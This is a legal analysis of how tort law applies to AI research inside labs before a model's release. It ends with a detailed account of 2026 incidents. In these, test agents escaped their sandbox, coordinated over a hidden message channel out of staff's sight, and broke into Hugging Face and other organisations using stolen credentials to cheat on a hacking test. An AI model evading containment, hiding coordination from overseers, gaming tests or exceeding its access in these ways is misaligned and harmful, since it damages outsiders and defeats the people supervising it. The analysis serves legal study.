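# Tort liability and AI research done inside labs

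## What is tort liability, and what do AI labs do before release?

Tort law makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. For example, a careless driver who breaks a cyclist's leg commits a tort, as does a factory owner whose chemicals seep into a neighbour's well. The injured person brings the case, rather than the state as in a criminal trial, and the usual outcome is a payment of money. In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their rivals are based, tort law is mainly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case.

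A common view in AI policy is that tort law barely affects research inside AI companies, or labs, because that research injures no outsider until the lab releases a model. Release means giving anyone outside the lab access to the model, whether by selling it, offering it through an online service or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the view is right, the threat of a lawsuit gives labs little reason to be careful when they build and first use their most capable systems. Testing the view requires knowing what a claimant must prove and what labs do with their models before release.

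### What a claimant must prove

The usual claim after an accident is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls it "the common law's most general and flexible cause of action". Suppose a man fells a tree in his garden without ropes and it lands on his neighbour's greenhouse. To recover the cost, the neighbour must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

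Duty is a legal obligation to take care toward people in the claimant's position. The neighbour can easily establish a duty, since American courts generally hold that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to other people or their property owes them reasonable care. Courts are much less willing to find a duty where the only loss is financial or emotional.

Breach means that the man took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Under Judge Learned Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the missing precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If ropes for the afternoon cost $200, and an unroped tree has a one in ten chance of crushing a $5,000 greenhouse, the expected loss is $500,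 so a reasonable person would pay for the ropes. Few cases supply such clean numbers and juries rarely do the calculation, but they weigh burden against risk in the same way.

Causation has two parts. First, the neighbour must show that the greenhouse would have survived if the man had taken proper care. If the ropes would have snapped and the tree would have fallen the same way even with proper care, his carelessness made no difference. Second, the harm must be of the kind whose risk made the felling careless. A passer-by who walks into a lamp-post while staring at the fallen tree would probably fail the second part.

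Damage means an actual loss. If the tree lands a metre short of the glass, the neighbour has no negligence claim, however reckless the felling was.

Strict liability does not require proof of breach. If the man blasts out the stump with dynamite and a rock goes through the neighbour's roof, the neighbour need not show that he was careless, because courts class blasting as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, meaning one that stays risky even when done carefully. The neighbour must still prove causation and damage.

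Products liability is a set of special rules for injuries caused by defective products that were sold or otherwise distributed. If a chainsaw's brake fails because of a manufacturing fault and the saw cuts a man's arm, he can sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. When the complaint is about the design or the warnings, the inquiry is closer to negligence. These rules apply only to products that are distributed commercially. If a man built a saw in his shed for his own use and hurt a neighbour with it, the neighbour would have to sue for negligence instead.

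A claimant who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which are money to make good the loss. Here, they would cover the price of a new greenhouse and whatever was growing in the old one. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but they generally keep them for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, such as consciously disregarding other people's safety. A court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A neighbour who sees the man cutting the trunk on the wrong side might ask for one, but would have to persuade a judge that serious harm was likely and that money afterwards would not repair it.

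### Liability after harm and regulation before it

Apart from injunctions, tort law operates after somebody is hurt, while regulation can operate before. A town council could require a permit to fell a tree, insist on ropes, send an inspector, and fine the man for ignoring the rules even if the tree hit nothing. But the council would have to know in advance which precautions matter and employ people to check. A court in a negligence case doesn't have to do either, because it examines one accident afterward, with evidence of what happened. But liability affects how the man fells the tree only if he expects to pay for any harm. That expectation depends on there being an injured person who can sue, a legal rule that covers the conduct, and enough money to pay the damages.

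The common law of torts matters for AI partly because, as Ramakrishnan points out, it governs a new technology automatically, before any legislature has acted. He describes current regulation of the development and release of AI models as "anemic". He defends negligence as the best doctrinal basis for AI liability but concludes that liability alone is inadequate. He also wants government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks of their work.

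### What happens inside the lab

Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own AI model inside the company, whether or not the lab ever releases it. In the standard account, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define the term as the use of a system that only the developing organisation can access. They add that an internal system may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers later see, and that outsiders know very little about how labs use such systems.

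A lab's exclusive use of a model can be short, long or permanent. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that Anthropic made substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing it. A lab can use an internal model in its legal or personnel department like any other office software. Pistillo is most concerned about labs using internal models to design, train and improve further models. Labs have moved some way towards automated AI research, which is AI research and development carried out largely by AI systems.

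Much of the work is programming and repair. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a few lines of text and access to the live computing cluster, with permissions that let it make changes. In about two hours, Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

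Models also run experiments. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while producing the same result. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns against reading the absolute multiple as a real-world gain, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. In another project, Claude agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools) studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best attainable. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly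 $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Claude also reviews each proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before the change goes in. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company told investors that Claude increasingly generates and processes training data and automates evaluations and safety audits, and that each version helps to build the next. So one unreleased model may be writing the tests for another, or preparing its successor's training data.

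### How much of the research is automated

The figures that follow are the labs' own unless another source appears beside them.

Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The count covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. In October 2026 the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public, which put Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90%. The two numbers may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" in the filing and acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics.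 A share of code is also not a share of research, and Anthropic itself calls lines of code an imperfect measure that captures quantity over quality.

A second measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, is meant to track research more closely. It grades the company's research and development work on a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the model does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic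 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company conceded that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

According to the same disclosure, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A blocked decision was not necessarily dangerous, and Mint does not break the figure down by type.

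In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents in its research organisation had worked fewer hours than people before June, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

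METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has provided an outside check on one of the two companies, Anthropic, spending eleven weeks examining its research with access to confidential material. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's main estimate, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR called the 80% uncertain, and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic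 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even if these companies' own reports are considerably exaggerated, unreleased models do a large part of their technical work on real computer systems, while people supervise loosely.

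### Three versions of the claim

The claim that tort law has almost no effect on AI research inside labs can mean at least three things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

1. *Internal research has no outside victims.* An outside victim is a person or organisation, neither the lab nor its staff, that suffers a loss the law may recognise. On this version the negligence claimant's last element, damage, is always missing, because the code, the experiments and the mistakes all stay in the building. This is a claim of fact. The relevant evidence is what labs' internal systems have done, including the incidents of 2026 in which they broke into other organisations' computers.

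2. *Internal research may have outside victims, but the liability rules do not apply to it.* Here the obstacle is legal doctrine. Products liability depends on distribution, and Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the limits on its scope. Someone who holds this version in full must say something similar about negligence and about strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and must also deal with any statute that reaches work inside labs, a matter that legislators have fought over since California's SB 1047.

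3. *The rules apply, but they do not charge labs for the largest risks.* Suppose the man with the tree has $3,000 to his name and the house next door is worth $3 million. He is judgment-proof, meaning that he cannot pay the full damages a court could award, and so the prospect of paying them deters him too little. A lab is far richer, but the disasters that worry AI researchers are far larger too. At the extreme are what the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls uninsurable risks, risks of harm so large that nobody could collect a damages award for it. This version is about economics, and a lab could lose every lawsuit that outsiders bring against it without proving it false.

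A single outside victim would disprove the first version but not the other two. The second and third cannot both be true of the same piece of research, because under the third, the rules apply. They also need different remedies. If the rules don't cover research inside labs, a court or legislature could extend them. If no lab could pay for the worst outcomes, extending the rules would not solve the problem. A remedy would have to make labs either pay before a catastrophe or arrange in advance for someone else to pay.

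## Which liability rules apply before a model is released?

Products liability is the branch of tort law least likely to apply before a model is released. American lawyers often begin with the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises state case law. Restatements are not legislation, but courts frequently adopt their rules. Under section 1 of the volume on products liability, a business is liable if it "sells or distributes a defective product" and the defect injures someone or damages property. A lab that trains a model and runs it only on its own computers has not sold or distributed it, so this rule does not apply, even if the model is defective.

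Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major tort suit over a chatbot built on a large general-purpose model, a federal trial judge in Florida held that the chatbot was a product. In 2023, a federal court and a state court in California reached opposite conclusions about whether social media platforms are products. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled the question for software. A ruling that software is a product would not help an outsider hurt by an unreleased model, because the lab has not distributed the model.

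### Harm without a sale

Ramakrishnan works through five situations in which a developer's carelessness leads to serious harm and products liability offers the victim little or nothing.

A lab might guard its model's weights so poorly that a malicious insider steals them and uses a dangerous capability to kill many people. The general duty of care in negligence applies even though the lab has sold nothing, because storing dangerous weights badly creates a risk of physical harm. The lab would answer that the thief did the killing. Courts sometimes excuse a defendant when a criminal is the immediate cause of the harm, but they often refuse to when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant, at least if the harm was very serious and easy to foresee. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that whoever possesses anthrax must take care to prevent anyone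 from stealing it and killing with it.

Weights can also be lost on the way to an authorized recipient. Suppose a lab sends its model to a government agency for classified safety testing, takes too few precautions, and loses it to a foreign adversary who uses it to kill people. Here too, the victims could sue for negligence but not under products liability. Labs do move weights physically, as when OpenAI's representatives, accompanied by armed guards, carried the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

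It is less clear which rules apply when a lab releases a model openly. A lab might publish a model's weights without testing whether the model encourages self-harm, and a teenager might download it and be hurt. If the lab gave the model away to promote its paid services, a court might call that commercial distribution, since the Restatement covers free goods that a business hands out to promote its trade. If the lab had no commercial motive, the teenager's family would almost certainly have to rely on negligence.

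The remaining two cases involve models that the public cannot obtain. In the first, a lab that thinks its model too dangerous to release gives a copy to a trusted outside tester without making the checks that would have exposed a malicious employee there, and the employee steals the model and misuses it. In the second, a lab keeps a model to itself but uses it as a sales agent on online message boards to persuade people to subscribe to the lab's other chatbots. In one conversation the model endorses a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Even though the lab distributed only the model's words, the brother can sue for negligence if the lab was careless and the harm was foreseeable.

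Negligence law can apply before a model is released, because the claimant has to show careless conduct and resulting harm, and neither depends on a sale. It covers cases such as stolen weights, or an agent that breaks into another company's computers while working on the lab's own code. It also covers a model that chats with strangers, though such a model has arguably been released already. The general claim that no liability rule in American law applies to internal research is therefore wrong. Ramakrishnan describes ordinary negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Negligence law still has gaps, mainly for purely financial loss.

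### Why not call an unreleased model a product?

In *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), California's Supreme Court extended products liability from sellers to businesses that lease goods. A court could in principle extend it again by treating internal deployment as a kind of distribution. Ramakrishnan opposes this, partly because all earlier extensions concerned businesses that were part of a supply chain and had a commercial motive.

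He also worries about the side effects of extending the rules. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution is liable for its defects, including the shop that sold it. Suppose a lab gives away a model without commercial motive, and the model tells suicidal users where to find tall buildings. A hobbyist downloads it and builds it into a free app. If a court counts the lab's gift as distribution, the hobbyist's app would seem to count too. A judge could exempt the hobbyist, but each exemption would make the law harder to predict. This is a good objection to extending the rules to open release, but a weaker one to extending them to internal deployment, because hobbyists can't build on a model that never leaves the lab.

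The better objection to applying design-defect law to internal research is that jurors would have to decide questions that don't fit it well. Under California's standard instruction on defective design, jurors weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible. But developers find a model's weights through automated trial and error, rather than designing them as an engineer designs a brake. When something goes wrong inside a lab, the complaint will usually be about procedure, such as how thoroughly staff tested the model or whether anyone was watching it. Under a negligence instruction, jurors would decide those questions directly.

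To illustrate the difficulty, Ramakrishnan describes a monitoring model that a lab uses internally to check the output of all its other models for misuse. Suppose it runs separately, feeds nothing back to the models it monitors, and fails to detect a customer's cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Under products liability, the victims would have to argue about whether the monitor was a component of the chatbot the customer used. In a negligence case, they could simply argue that the lab's monitoring was inadequate.

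Products liability also grew out of consumer protection, and judges still apply it partly from the consumer's point of view. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over fertiliser that a third party had turned into a weapon, because the claimant couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. An unreleased model has no consumers outside the lab, so anyone it might hurt there would, like that claimant, be a bystander and not a consumer.

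Ramakrishnan thinks that products liability can supplement negligence for models that labs have released, but cannot replace it.

### Is training a model like blasting?

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities arises from carrying on the activity, so a quarry that blasts rock must pay for the damage even if it has sold nothing to the victim. Under section 20 of the Restatement volume on physical harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. If courts put the training of advanced models in this class, a lab would be liable for the kind of physical harm that made training dangerous, whether or not it had released anything.

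*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) considers strict liability for both training and deploying advanced AI systems. Renee Henson defended strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI models in a 2024 *Temple Law Review* article.

Weil argues for strict liability partly because of a limit he sees in negligence. Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the grocery store endangers more pedestrians, but if he drives well, few judges would let a jury find him careless for choosing that route. Strict liability would make him pay for the extra accidents, so he would take the route only if he valued the view more than the added risk. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that frontier AI has the same problem in a worse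 form. Some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court cannot name the precaution that the lab should have taken. If a lab took every known precaution and its model still escaped its test environment and disabled a hospital's equipment, an injured patient would, on Weil's account, lose a negligence case but win under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead at all can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid thought that people should not play cricket where they can't avoid putting others at substantial risk. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that told a jury it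 could not have prevented its model's behaviour would be inviting punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. In every case he found, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

This seems right under current law, but nearly all of the evidence concerns release. *Lance* was about putting a drug on the market, and the AI lawsuits are mostly about chatbots already in public use. A jury could find that training a model was careless in itself only by deciding that a reasonable company would not have started, even though several competitors were doing the same thing. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims of this kind because they think the question belongs to another branch of government or because they defer to ordinary social norms. The gap Weil describes is probably narrower than he claims, but some of it remains, and it is wider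 before release than after.

His other argument is about causation. Even if the hospital patient proves that the lab should have run more tests, she must also show that those tests would have prevented the accident, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the model arrived at its behaviour. Ramakrishnan has a stronger answer here, because courts have met this problem many times and often relaxed the standard of proof. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still ordered full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if conduct is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident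 then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. An outsider injured by a badly tested model could rely on the same reasoning.

#### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan raises the objection to classifying AI as abnormally dangerous that courts have generally imposed this kind of strict liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. A quarry is strictly liable for its blasting, for example, but the manufacturer of the dynamite is not. This objection is among the strongest after release, and it is a serious obstacle to suing a lab when a customer misuses a model. It has almost no force before release, because a lab that trains a model or runs it internally is using the dangerous thing itself, as the quarry does.

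Common usage is another obstacle. Driving kills far more people than blasting, but it cannot count as abnormally dangerous under the current Restatement because nearly everyone drives. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to become common too. He cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest system within a year and a half. Whether this matters depends on how a court describes the activity. Using a model that can find security flaws may well become common, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a judge who looked at training by itself could reasonably call it uncommon.

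A court would then have to decide which models are abnormally dangerous. A model able to attack critical infrastructure by itself might qualify, but Ramakrishnan asks whether one that can only find flaws in code would too, and whether it matters if that code is sophisticated or simple. He thinks any sensible answer would depend on how likely the model is to cause serious harm and how good the reasons are for taking the risk, which juries already consider in negligence cases. The decision is even harder for training, because a lab may not know what a model can do until it has trained it.

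Ramakrishnan's most general objection is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, while the company captures only some of the good it does. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user misuses an answer to harm himself, it may train the model to refuse far too often, and thousands of people with ordinary questions will go without help. Weil proposes that governments subsidise the beneficial work directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to make the model refuse those questions. A subsidy precise enough to change it would take great expertise to run, and he doubts that a legislature would pass one.

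The medicine example doesn't apply to an unreleased model, whatever its merits for chatbots, because there are no public users to turn away. Strict liability would still make research more expensive, including research on safety and cyberdefence, and some of that research benefits people who never pay the lab for it. But the objection is weaker here than in the cases Ramakrishnan has in mind. He also argues that strict liability gives worse incentives when the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, but that argument is more about deterrence than legal doctrine.

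These points make the case for strict liability stronger before release than after, but strict liability for this work is still a proposal. A claimant would have to persuade a judge that training a model, or running it internally, remains highly dangerous even when the lab takes reasonable care. The lab would reply that good isolation and monitoring make the risk small. The two sides would then be arguing about what good precautions can achieve, much as they would in a negligence case. A legislature could avoid that argument by imposing strict liability for certain AI activities.

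### Could a lab be liable for what its agents do?

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work. If a pizza company's driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the company is liable even if it hired and trained the driver carefully. Several scholars want to apply this rule to AI, so that the developer or user of a system would pay when the system does something that would be a tort if a person did it.

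Vicarious liability does not require a sale, and it fits unreleased models better than released ones, because an agent working on a lab's own research acts for the lab. Ramakrishnan notes that an open model no longer acts on the developer's behalf once someone has downloaded it, just as a charity's former trainee does not act for the charity in his next job.

An employer is vicariously liable only for what an employee does within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement of Agency, an employee acts outside that scope when he follows an independent course of conduct that he doesn't intend to serve any purpose of his employer's. Suppose a lab tells an AI agent to speed up a training run, and the agent takes computing power from another company to do it. The theft serves the task, so the lab is arguably liable. If the agent instead drops its task and defrauds a stranger for some unrelated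 end, the lab has a good defence. The rule would work worst for an agent pursuing goals of its own, which is the behaviour that worries safety researchers most. Courts could define the scope of an AI agent's work more broadly, but they would be inventing a new kind of vicarious liability.

It is also hard to decide when a machine has committed a tort. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty with deliberate acts, because a model that hires a hitman has pursued an end, and that is enough for legal intent whether or not the model is conscious. Negligence is harder, because a court would need a standard of reasonable behaviour for the machine. Some scholars suggest comparing its error rate with that of competent people doing the same job. But if nearly every good doctor uses the same diagnostic model, the comparison becomes circular. For a general-purpose agent, there may be no comparable group.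 No human profession does what a large group of research agents does in an afternoon, and Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose other AI systems for the comparison.

His more basic objection is that vicarious liability focuses on the model's conduct when the court should be examining the developer's. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat because it looked the mushroom up in a faulty database supplied by its developer. The model may have acted reasonably, and a court that considered only the model's conduct would miss that the developer acted unreasonably. He therefore thinks vicarious liability could at most supplement negligence. The one advantage he grants it is that it could make developers pay when a model defrauds someone, since negligence law usually gives no remedy for purely financial loss.

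### The European Union's rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. According to DataGuidance, the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) add that the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

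The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Placing a product on the market means supplying it for the first time, which a lab does not do while it keeps a model to itself. Putting a product into service is broader. Under Article 4, it means using the product in the Union for the first time as part of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before then.

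That definition does not require the user to be someone other than the maker. The same article says that a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". Together, these provisions seem to cover a lab that builds a model and first uses it for business in its own European office. If in-house use never counted, it would be hard to explain why the text mentions people who make products for themselves. The opposite reading is still possible. The definition's phrase "whether in return for payment or free of charge" suggests one party supplying another, and a lab might also argue that research is not yet a commercial activity. No court has decided the point under the directive, which does not apply until December.

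To count as putting a model into service, the first use must also take place in the Union. If an American lab's staff use a model only in San Francisco, on American servers, the lab has probably not put it into service in Europe, even if the model damages a computer in Lyon. Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence would be much weaker once the lab's engineers in Dublin began to work with the model.

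The bigger limit is that only natural persons have a right to compensation under Article 5 of the directive, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If a lab's agent wiped the servers of a photo-storage business, the business would have no claim under the directive, but a customer who lost her family pictures might. If the agent only copied the pictures, she would probably have no claim, since copying doesn't destroy or corrupt them.

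Parts of the directive would help an individual with a valid claim. A court can order the lab to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The lab can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That situation is very close to Weil's case of behaviour that science cannot predict, where the European rule would favour the lab.

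A company whose systems were damaged by an internal model would have to sue under national negligence law, which the European Union left in place alongside the directive. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, for businesses as well as individuals. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

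The table sets out what each rule requires and how far it extends to a model that has not left the lab.

| Rule | Trigger | Reach before release |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that causes foreseeable harm, usually to people or property | Covers training, storage of weights and internal use, but seldom purely financial loss |
| Products liability (US) | Commercial sale or distribution of a defective product | None while the model stays inside the lab |
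| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Carrying on an uncommon activity that stays highly risky despite reasonable care | Could cover training and internal use if a court or legislature classified them this way |
| Vicarious liability | A tort by an agent acting within the scope of its work | Could cover a lab's own AI agents if courts treated them like employees |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Placing a defective product on the EU market, or first using it commercially in the EU, after 8 December 2026 | Arguably covers first in-house use in the EU, but only individuals can claim |

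## What happened when labs' internal AI agents harmed outsiders in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Hugging Face had no part in the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have in order to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could still download software packages through a server on OpenAI's network that was connected to the internet, and on 8 July agents exploited a flaw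 in that server to get online. The research model, which only a few OpenAI staff used, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they left one another messages on the package server. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later complaint alleging that about 1,200 agents used this hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. The 700 figure comes from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

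The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the hidden channel. Agents that were stuck guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. Most of them already had an answer that would pass, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found the answer.

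On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on 41 of its dataset servers. They gained full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also took a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account and re-posted some private data in public datasets.

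Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Dubach, who summarises the company's timeline, counts 17,613 recorded actions and gives 13 July as the day Hugging Face cut off access. On 16 July the company disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI took longer, recognising its own agents only twelve days after they escaped onto the internet and seven days after Hugging Face shut them out. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert flagged agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, but the attack at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed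 that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Incidents in training runs and other research

The July break-in happened during a capability test, but OpenAI's agents had already misused Hugging Face's site during other work. On 13 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it searched using a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed online. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated research found six exposed credentials and used them to set up a repository and a small relay program on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July attack.

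On 9 July, an agent also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The application later served as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint that Constantin describes also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and attacks on Australian government websites. One of the Australian sites contained health information, according to the National Law Review. Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and posted ChatGPT users' images online.

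On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which two Claude models and an internal model broke into three organisations during capability tests that the company had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

Internal research has therefore had victims outside the labs. The problem extends beyond hacking tests, since OpenAI's agents also used strangers' credentials in a training run and in unrelated research.

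### Could Hugging Face prove carelessness?

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, it could seek the money it spent investigating the break-in, replacing credentials and checking its servers. It would have unusually good evidence that OpenAI breached its duty of care, because OpenAI has published so much of that evidence.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the hidden message channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were scanning OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked the package server offline, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff blocked the flaws they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again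 the next day.

A jury applying Judge Hand's test would weigh the burden of keeping those tests off for longer against the risk that agents which had just taken over one server would take over something else. OpenAI would reply that its staff had closed the hole, had told the software's developer about it and knew of no other. It would add that labs measure hacking ability to decide what safeguards a model needs. But OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) treats the report as evidence that the company missed or ignored several warnings. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behaviour. Hugging Face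 would not have to prove recklessness, since negligence requires only ordinary carelessness.

After 20 July, OpenAI blocked the research environment's outbound connections and removed the package server from it. Stricter isolation was evidently possible, but courts generally don't let a claimant use a defendant's later repairs to prove that it was careless.

Causation would also favour Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept the tests off after 5 July, the agents would not have been running on 11 July. OpenAI could point out that the agents escaped the second time through a separate flaw that nobody knew about, so repairing the first flaw more thoroughly would have made no difference. That is a good answer to the complaint that OpenAI repaired its server badly, but a poor one to the complaint that it should have waited or kept hacking agents away from any server with an internet connection.

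The harm was also of the expected kind, since a company sandboxes hacking agents to keep them from hacking outsiders. OpenAI's agents had already used Hugging Face credentials in May, although there is no sign that the people who restarted the tests knew this.

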